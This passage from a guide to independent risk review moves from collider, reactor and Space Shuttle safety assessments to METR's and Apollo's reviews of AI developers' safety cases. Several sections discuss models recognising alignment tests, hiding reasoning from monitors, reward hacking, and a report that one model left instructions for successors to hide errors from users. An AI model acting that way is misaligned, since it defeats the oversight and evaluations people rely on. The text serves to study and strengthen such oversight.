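These are upper limits rather than estimates, and Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero. But if a limit is the only reassurance available, a decision-maker has to ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were that high. Kent thought nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He therefore rejected a risk with the same expected number of deaths, especially since society usually treats one huge loss as at least as bad as many small ones with the same total.

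The CERN physicists wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years, although their own limit would allow an average of one destroyed Earth over that time. The first version of the committee's report described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The committee withdrew this wording after Kent complained. But Kent understood that the government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

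The limits based on the Moon's survival were also weaker than they looked. They were set at a strangelet rate that would still have given the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. A limit at the usual 95% confidence level would be about three times higher, for the same reason that n years without an accident give an upper bound of about 3/n on the annual accident rate.

Kent also complained that nobody had decided in advance how small a risk had to be to be acceptable. British radiation policy at the time aimed to keep the yearly risk to a small group of people near a waste site below 1 in a million. Kent scaled this up to the whole population and got a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, before counting future generations. Some officials preferred to compare RHIC with the natural risk from asteroids, at perhaps 1 in a billion a year. Kent answered that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an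 avoidable one. His figure is disputable because it leaves out the value of what the experiment might discover, but he was right that physicists at the laboratories concerned shouldn't have set the standard.

In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent also recommended that someone take on the job of finding flaws in the safety case. Working scientists tend to drop an idea that has a 1% chance of being right, which is sensible in research but dangerous in a review like this one.

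### The 2008 review at CERN

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) revived the fear of black holes. Some theories suggested that space has extra dimensions and that gravity is much stronger at very short distances. If so, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. CERN's management, which had commissioned a safety report in 2003, asked five physicists to update it before the machine started.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth. They recognised that this comparison had the same gap as the one for RHIC, since the products of cosmic-ray collisions move fast and those of the LHC may not. For black holes they relied on detailed work by Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale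 black holes*. That work has three layers, each of which supposes that the one before has failed:

1. A microscopic black hole should decay almost at once. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes radiate their mass away, and quantum mechanics implies more generally that an object made from ordinary particles can decay back into them. But no experiment had detected this radiation directly.
2. If black holes didn't decay, most would carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made them too, and ordinary matter slows charged objects in a well-understood way. The Earth would have stopped the lighter ones and the Sun the heavier ones, yet both have lasted for billions of years.
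3. If black holes were stable and also lost their charge, those from cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth and Sun and leave no evidence. Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them.

The third layer depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its unusual strength to its normal one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to become dangerous, even if it grew at the fastest possible rate. If the distance is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old, even if they grew at the slowest possible rate. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies at every distance.

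Ellis and colleagues could use RHIC's results to assess the risk from strangelets. The results fitted the assumption that heavy-ion collisions behave like a hot furnace, and implied that the LHC was even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. Ellis and colleagues pointed out that the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions would test this assumption. Reviewers of other facilities could ask for a similar test, so that the operator finds out early if an assumption is wrong.

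The physics was much more careful than in 1999, but the choice of reviewers was no better. Four of the five worked in CERN's theory division, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had written a paper on which the review relied heavily. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano also spoke at a conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that low can only be P(X|A), because nobody can be that sure the argument is sound.

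Ord and colleagues admired the layered argument but also wanted evidence that the risk would be small if the argument was flawed. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for such a figure. This criticism seems a little harsh, because even if all three layers failed, the LHC could make black holes only if gravity behaved in an exotic way for which there was no evidence. But the request was fair, and someone other than a particle physicist should probably have helped to answer it.

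The analysis also has to be repeated when the machine changes. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did this in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They also considered sources of natural black holes that earlier studies had left out.

### Why several arguments are worth more than one precise one

With a single argument, the total risk can't be lower than the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the risk if it is. Adding a second argument lowers this limit, but making the first more precise doesn't. Suppose two rough arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is 1 in 10,000. A single polished argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is ten times more likely to fail.

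For RHIC, suppose the theory that rules out strangelets has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the evidence from exploding stars still limits the risk to 1 in 50 million. The combined limit is about 1 in 50 billion, or 0.12 expected deaths, compared with 120 using the exploding-star limit alone. That is no lower than the committee's best limit from the Moon, but it doesn't depend on treating lower-energy collisions between iron nuclei as a fair substitute for RHIC's.

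Combining arguments works only if they don't share a weakness. Kent warned that the limits from cosmic rays also depend on theory, so a mistake in the theory might undermine both those limits and the theoretical argument. If the second rough argument is flawed in 20% of the cases where the first is, both fail once in 500 times, which is more often than the single polished argument does. Reviewers should therefore list the data, theories and people that each argument depends on, and look for anything that appears twice. Ord and colleagues also recommend that separate groups repeat the calculations, and that one team look for faults while another makes the assessment.

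### The Reactor Safety Study

No event can test the collider reviews, because nobody would survive to record a failure. Reactors and spacecraft have had accidents, so reviewers can compare some early estimates with what happened.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, was the first full quantitative risk assessment of nuclear power plants. The team examined two American reactors of different types using event trees and fault trees, and took most failure rates from industrial records and the judgement of engineers. They gave each rate a range, then drew repeatedly at random from these ranges to calculate a range for the result. They then sorted the accidents by how much radioactivity they would release, and used weather and population data to estimate deaths.

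The Reactor Safety Study concluded that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about once in 3,300, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. Its summary compared the risk from 100 reactors to the risk from meteorites, which was the part most people remembered.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then asked a committee under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, to review the study. The committee reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that their error bounds were "greatly understated". It blamed thin data, weak statistics and the difficulty of allowing for failures with a common cause.

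The study's treatment of common causes shows how false precision can arise. Where the team didn't know how closely two failures were linked, it calculated the probability of both twice, once as if they were independent and once as if they always happened together, and took the geometric mean. If each part fails once in 100 times, those extremes are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the mean is 1 in 1,000. That figure contains no information about how closely failures of the actual parts are linked.

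The Lewis committee nevertheless thought event trees and fault trees were sound methods and wanted regulators to use them more. It objected mainly to how confidently the report stated its results, and to a summary that described the report poorly and made the risk seem better understood than it was. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

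Two months later, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A pump failure led to the stuck relief valve described earlier, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. Little radioactivity escaped.

The accident at Three Mile Island supported the study's finding that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error mattered more than the sudden break of a large pipe, on which regulators had concentrated. The Lewis committee had complained that regulators weren't acting on this finding. But the study had mostly modelled operators failing to act, whereas at Three Mile Island the operators did something that made matters worse.

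The frequency is harder to judge. American power reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years by then. The study's central estimate implied a 2% chance of at least one meltdown in 400 reactor-years, and its upper bound implied an 11% chance. One accident in that time is consistent, at the 95% level, with any rate from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 70 per reactor-year. The central estimate therefore looks too low, while the upper bound remains plausible. This largely fits the Lewis committee's criticism, though the comparison is rough because the core melted only partly.

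Near misses can add to such thin evidence. In 1982 analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory collected events from 1969 to 1979 in which some safeguards had failed, and estimated how likely each had been to lead to serious core damage. They put the rate of such damage at between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 220 a year, though the nuclear industry argued that this was far too high. The method still required judgement, but it drew on many events instead of one.

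### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986 on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he described asking people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and managers said about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, Feynman remarked, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

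Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. Managers again said 1 in 100,000, an engineer at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers said 1 in 300, and an outside consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

NASA did have a reference class for the solid-fuel boosters, one of which caused the accident. About 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed. The safety officer who had studied them thought that great care might reduce this to 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The managers' figure had no comparable basis. Feynman found that they had also treated past luck as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal a third of the way through, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. But the designers had never intended the seal to erode, so the damage showed that they didn't understand how it behaved.

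The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. About 25 years later, NASA analysts recalculated the risk of the early flights using what they had since learned, and got about 1 in 10. They estimated that repairs and redesign had reduced it to about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. These figures also come from a model, and the analysts already knew about the losses of *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

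### What one accident can prove

The table compares the three estimates of the risk with what happened up to the loss of *Challenger*.

| Assumed risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights | Chance of 24 safe flights and then a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.025% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 22% | 0.79% |
| 1 in 10 (later recalculation) | 93% | 0.80% |

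*Challenger* was strong evidence against the managers, because the sequence of flights was nearly 800 times as likely on the engineers' estimate as on theirs. Someone who had been 99% sure that the managers were right, and had given the engineers the other 1%, should have become about 89% sure that the engineers were, though the managers could still have been right and very unlucky. But the sequence was almost equally likely whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, so it couldn't show which was closer to the truth. At 1 in 10, NASA would probably have lost a second shuttle within a few years if it had kept flying them unchanged.

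An accident gives evidence about the facility as it was, and the operator usually changes it afterwards. After the Challenger accident, for example, NASA spent more than two years redesigning the shuttle's boosters. Analysts also tend to estimate the accident rate just after something has gone wrong, which makes the rate look higher than if they had picked a date at random.

Reviewers can often learn more from the cause of an accident than from the fact that it happened. If the operator's analysis left out the cause, or assumed it couldn't occur, the argument was unsound, even if the probability was roughly right by luck. The same is true of near misses, which reviewers can look for before a disaster happens. Engineers had found eroded seals in the space shuttle's boosters well before the Challenger disaster in January 1986.

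## Testing the operator's written safety argument

By this stage, the reviewers have their own list of hazards and some idea of how likely each one is. The operator usually has a written argument that the facility is safe, which many industries call a safety case, and the reviewers have to decide whether it is sound.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole facility and divides it into smaller claims that should together imply it. The author offers evidence for each smaller claim and argues that the evidence is enough. That argument nearly always depends on assumptions, which the author may not have written down.

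*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. The main claim therefore needs a criterion for what is acceptable, and an operator who claims only that its plant is "safe" has given reviewers nothing to test. Suppose the operator of the propellant plant claims that an explosion will kill someone outside the fence less than once in 100,000 years. It might support this with four smaller claims:

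| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator knows every way a batch can overheat | A HAZOP by one team | The team missed nothing important | A second team finds another way |
| The cooling system will stop a batch from overheating | The last 25 pilot batches stayed cool | The full-size vessel sheds heat as well as the pilot vessel did | Calculations show that it sheds heat more slowly |
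| If the cooling fails, the emergency valve will empty the vessel in time | 200 successful tests with water | Hot, half-made propellant flows like water | The mixture thickens as it heats |
| If the vessel explodes anyway, the blast wall will protect the neighbours | Explosives makers' experience with similar walls | The explosion is no bigger than those the walls have withstood | The vessel holds more propellant than those factories did |

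All the evidence in the table could be accurate and the plant could still be dangerous, because each assumption might be false.

### How reviewers attack it

Reviewers can begin by assuming that every smaller claim is true and asking whether the main claim could still be false. Here it could, because none of the four claims covers the possibility that finished propellant explodes in the storehouse. Missing claims are hard to notice in a well-organised document, so reviewers should compare the document with the list of hazards they made before reading it.

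Next, reviewers assume each piece of evidence is accurate and ask whether the claim follows from it. For example, Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, partly because people could easily trick it into ignoring its rules. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR replied that this was barely any evidence, since a model can be easy to trick and still be good at complex work.

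Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or mean that the evidence doesn't support it. The last column of the table lists some. An operator can help by identifying the evidence its conclusion most depends on. METR complained that Anthropic had not made this clear, so a reader couldn't tell which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

The hardest test of a safety argument is whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. Suppose reviewers think there is an 80% chance that an AI model is aligned, and an aligned model would pass a certain test 98% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the reviewers' confidence to 99%. But if a misaligned model can recognise the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass raises their confidence only to 81%. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models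 for deception, warns of this problem in models that can both recognise tests and deceive.

A blog post from Redwood Research describes two ways to find out whether a test would catch a misaligned model. Researchers can check whether the model is capable of fooling the test, or they can train a similar model to misbehave and see whether the test catches it. The post argues that neither method yet gives strong support to alignment tests. METR had a similar doubt about Anthropic's results from the second method in 2025. Anthropic's auditors had caught planted behaviours that were broad, common and surprising, which is weak evidence that they would catch rare or subtle ones.

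Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require AI developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. For example, a developer may assume that it has considered every important threat, that the test tasks are a fair substitute for real ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Many of these assumptions can't yet be justified. Stating them would still help reviewers, who could focus on the weakest ones without first having to discover them.

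### Why regulators don't just use a checklist

A checklist is based on past failures, so it works well for an ammonia store but badly for a plant whose failures nobody has seen. A regulator can instead require a safety case, in which the operator, who knows the process best, explains why it is safe. This also allows the operator to use a design that no rule anticipated. Britain switched to safety cases for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit one for each installation.

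The disadvantage of a written safety argument is that judging it takes more skill than working through a checklist. A regulator with few experts may do better with a mediocre checklist than with a persuasive document that nobody on its staff can challenge.

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them start from the conclusion and gather support for it. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the STPA hazard analysis method, has argued that this invites confirmation bias, and that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He concluded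 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk.

This criticism is right about how people write safety cases, but independent review can partly correct the problem. The commissioner could pay a second team to use the same evidence to write the strongest argument that the facility is dangerous. If that argument is about as convincing as the operator's, the evidence doesn't settle whether the facility is safe.

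### METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report

AI developers' risk reports are similar to safety cases, and METR has reviewed a series of Anthropic's. The first, in October 2025, was a pilot that Anthropic described as practice for possible future obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. It concerned sabotage, in which a misaligned model takes harmful actions on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

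Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and made three general claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks.
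- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one conversation to the next.

METR judged each major claim by three criteria. Adequacy of information concerns whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily fill. Analytical rigour concerns whether the reasoning supports the claim and the confidence with which it is stated. Agreement concerns whether METR believed the claim, on this evidence or any other. Judging agreement separately is useful because a badly argued claim can still be true.

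METR also graded its objections. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue created real uncertainty about a claim but left the conclusion standing, and a critical issue would probably overturn it. METR's final review had nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones:

- Opus 4 might pursue misaligned goals by something like instinct, without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could read.
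- It might recognise tests of its alignment without any visible sign of having done so.
- For some routes to catastrophe, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the actions a model would have to take.

In the first two cases, the evidence might look the same if the claim were false. METR raised the same problem over reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 not to do this and wanted to show that the model hadn't merely learned to hide it. It pointed out that mentions of loopholes in the model's written reasoning had fallen at the same rate as the loopholes in its code. Anthropic believed the mentions would have fallen faster if the model were learning to hide the behavior, but METR saw no clear reason to expect that.

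METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low, largely because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. This was reasonable in 2025, but an argument that relies on a model's limited abilities becomes weaker as models become more capable.

The most productive part of the review was probably a list of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in ways that would make its written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic first said that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, including how Anthropic knew this, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what employees believed, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

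Anthropic responded mainly by changing the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. Some issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic dealt with more issues than the fall in their number.

### The review of March 2026

In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It published a separate review of each and described how the reviews differed, so readers could see which objections Anthropic had met by changing the report. Otherwise, an operator that quietly fixes its argument during a review can appear to have been right from the start. METR used an unredacted version of the report and its own measurements, including early results from tests it had not released.

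According to PulseAugur, a site that publishes machine-written summaries, METR again found the risk low but was concerned that the model might recognise alignment tests. If this is accurate, one of the significant issues from 2025 was still unresolved.

### What was wrong with the staff survey

METR's next review, in May 2026, was the one that found Anthropic's February report too weak to support its claim of a very low risk from automated research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff were using Opus 4.6. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, for four reasons:

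- Too few people took part.
- The answer options were too coarse.
- The survey framed its questions badly.
- METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

A 2025 METR experiment shows how large the last problem can be. Experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

A small sample has the same weakness as a short accident record. Suppose 15 people answer a survey and none thinks the model could do a researcher's job. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 18% of all staff could still think so. Asking more people would reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't correct the error if everyone misjudged the model in the same way.

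More seriously, a survey question can be too coarse to distinguish a small speedup from a large one. If the only question is whether the model could replace a researcher, someone whose work has become 10% faster will answer no, and so will someone whose work has become twice as fast. METR found a similar gap in Anthropic's overall argument, which had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic therefore needed to broaden its argument as well as improve its survey.

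METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one person's unanswered question as a "no". The error probably made little difference, but it favoured Anthropic's conclusion, as critics of safety cases would expect.

METR said that, based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed that the risk was very low because of later evidence from its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence because Anthropic had released the model and many customers would have had reason to publicise such a success. It would be much weaker evidence about a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

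Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR wrote a second review that accounted for the expected changes. But METR recommended that readers use the first review, which assessed Anthropic's original argument. METR also suggested a larger sample, different framing, finer answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

Reviewers who distrust a kind of evidence only when it is reassuring are biased, but METR later applied the same standard to an alarming result. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae, METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

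### When a low risk has passed a warning threshold

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, ran to 186 pages. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. The 2025 pilot report had relied on the models' limited capabilities, and Anthropic could no longer do so as easily.

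METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

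METR gave the section on automated research a more thorough review in November, as part of its separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

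These two findings are compatible. If a reaction runs away at 120°C, a sensible operator sets the alarm at 80°C, so the plant is still fairly safe when the alarm sounds. Anthropic's threshold has a similar purpose. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. A mistake about the threshold could therefore delay these precautions even if the present risk is low.

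According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. AI automation, rather than extra computing power or some other input, must also plausibly be the cause.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

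The public wording, "less than two", could be defended as accurate for a factor of 1.97, but the uncertainty in any such estimate, including METR's own for October, is far larger than 0.03. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Reviewers should compare the public version of a claim with the private one, and object if the operator has removed the uncertainty as well as the confidential details.

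Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on the speed of Anthropic's progress and on where the company stood relative to its policy. Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Speaking for herself, she thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold.

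The disagreement is partly about what the threshold means. The threshold refers to overall progress, but METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, which may be faster. Anthropic could have avoided some of this dispute by specifying how progress would be measured when it set the threshold.

### Apollo's four claims about OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training. A safety case for training is harder to write than one for a finished product, because the model doesn't exist when the run begins and changes until it ends. The developer has to argue that its safeguards would work for whatever model emerges, and recheck the argument as the run goes on. OpenAI announced its outside assessors in November and said their work would complement its safety cases, according to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz.

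Apollo's assessment at OpenAI fits this approach well because it aims to verify or falsify four stated claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. The second and third columns of the table are illustrations and do not come from Apollo.

| Claim | What could falsify it | Why a clean result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | The scoring system gave a higher reward when the model hid its errors | Reviewers can read only a sample of the model's training attempts |
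| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | The model disables a safeguard during a test | The model recognises the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | The logs contain a confirmed attempt | The monitors were not looking for that kind of attempt |
| Developers could detect the reasoning behind subversion | A model trained to misbehave does so without revealing it in its reasoning | The experiment used a less capable model |

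No number of clean results can prove these claims, because one good counterexample could still disprove any of them. A favourable report from Apollo should therefore describe how hard Apollo looked for counterexamples. Apollo has promised to publish its methods and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

OpenAI has already found some evidence that bears on the first claim. UA.News says OpenAI reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If Apollo's assessment covers that model, OpenAI will have to explain why its training did not encourage this.

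Apollo Research has argued that testing only the finished model won't be enough to detect a model that schemes against its developers. It wants outsiders either to assess training runs or to verify the developer's claims about them. An assessor of a training run could examine saved copies of the model from different stages, the tasks and rewards used to train it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. This response may be especially informative, because a run can produce a well-behaved model by luck even if staff ignored them all.

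### Cotra's case for publishing evidence first

Some people dispute that outsiders should start from the developer's claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company has publicly made a set of claims covering all the important questions. In her view, it is too early to talk of auditing because researchers do not yet have settled ways to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control.

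Cotra wants outsiders to work more like scientists. They would form hypotheses about the risk, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but could form their own view of what the evidence means. She expects three benefits:

- Companies would learn enough about one another's safety methods to copy and test them. Sharing such details privately with a competitor is difficult, both socially and legally.
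- Scientists outside the industry could help to set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but have less to gain from faster development.
- The public could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) partly supports her. It thinks outside evaluators can check companies' claims but can't yet certify a system as safe, because the science is too young.

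Operators have a serious objection to publishing the evidence. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions in November made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was speeding up its research could help others go faster and so increase the danger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic of rapid AI progress who complained that the report "is missing too much". Cotra accepts that reviewers can't publish everything. But if operators redact the most persuasive evidence, publishing the rest gives readers much less than she hopes for.

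Reviewers should not give up on safety cases simply because current ones are vague. They can ask the operator to restate each claim with a number, a date and a method of measurement, and report any claim it can't restate. One reason to keep safety cases is that open-ended research has no natural end, whereas somebody usually has to decide by a certain date whether a facility may run. Another is that reviewers can't show an operator has broken a claim unless the claim is definite.

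Testing stated claims works best when experts already agree on what would show a claim to be false. For example, a network engineer can check in a day or two whether a test network can reach the internet. Cotra's approach is better when there is no such agreement, as with the claim that a model behaves the same when nobody is watching. Reviewers who tried to verify that claim now would mostly be checking that the developer had run its own tests correctly.

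A single review can use both approaches. At Tooele, reviewers could check the Army's claims about ordinary munitions against its tests at Johnston Island, but the aluminium bombs needed new research before there was any claim worth testing.

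## Gathering evidence inside a frontier AI developer

When an operator's argument leaves a question open, reviewers can gather their own evidence. At the propellant plant, they might put their own thermometers in the mixing vessel. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR gathered evidence at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and by how much. This matters for safety because, as METR explains, AI that greatly accelerated its own development could suddenly acquire extreme and risky abilities.

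### Writing down the rival explanations

Suppose a developer's newest models score much better than the old trend predicted. AI assistance could be the reason, but so could a bigger computing budget or a favorable choice of tests. Reviewers who start with one explanation will probably find records that fit it, because most records fit several. So they should list the explanations before asking for data, and work out what each one predicts.

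The predictions in this table are illustrative. The records and conclusions are METR's, as reported by Infobae and by Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Possible explanation | What it predicts | Records METR obtained | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests exaggerate progress | Scores rise faster than performance on messier work | Test scores, sample tasks and answers | Possible, because the tests favour work that is easy to check |
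| The earlier rate was unusually slow | Progress before 2025 lagged behind what was normal | Scores of older models | Possible |
| Computing power for training grew faster | Its growth sped up at about the same time as progress | Computing used in each area of training | Confidently ruled out |
| Anthropic had more or better researchers | Progress follows hiring, or a few people account for most of it | Staff numbers, and which staff contributed to which advances | Factors other than AI may have mattered more than METR allowed |
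| AI helped with the research | Teams that use AI most speed up most | Surveys by team, code output, spending on AI agents | Probably the main cause by October 2026 |

Several of these can be true at once, so reviewers usually have to divide the credit between them.

METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on more computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. A result that contradicts the reviewers' expectations deserves slightly more trust, since they are less likely to have searched until they found what they wanted.

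Anthropic also gave METR its forecasts for a future model. Reviewers can use forecasts to test whether progress has sped up. If an index of ability used to rise by 15 points a year, it should rise by 7.5 points in the next six months at the old rate and by 15 at double that rate. Reviewers can record both predictions before the next model is ready and then see which is closer to the model's actual score.

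### Records, interviews and two very helpful insiders

METR worked from a long list of internal data. Besides the records in the table, Mowshowitz quotes its access to:

- measures of how efficiently Anthropic's training methods used computing power and data;
- Anthropic's own analyses of open questions about its progress;
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously;
- about 15 interviews with important staff.

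METR and Anthropic had agreed beforehand that the interviews would cover a wide range of topics but exclude particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld information it considered too sensitive. The project was separate from the employee-level access that Anthropic gave six METR staff in October.

Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring this kind of acceleration. Without such people, reviewers can spend weeks learning what a column in a spreadsheet means. But the insiders can shape the result without meaning to, because they know which data exist and the reviewers don't. To guard against this, reviewers should ask a few interviewees from other teams what records they would consult, then request any the insiders haven't mentioned. They should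 also repeat at least one of the insiders' calculations from the raw data.

### Using a developer's own past as the comparison

METR compared Anthropic with itself rather than with a large group of similar companies, because few such companies exist and they keep their best models and records private. Comparing the company with itself keeps many things roughly constant, such as how it defines a training run, and doesn't require competitors' secrets.

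The comparison used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. A simple average would be misleading because models take different tests, and a test that every new model passes does not show which is better. The Epoch index is instead based on the assumption that a model of ability *C* will score about 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))) on a test of difficulty *D*, where *s* is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they never took the same test, provided that other models' scores link the tests. Anthropic's version presumably works similarly.

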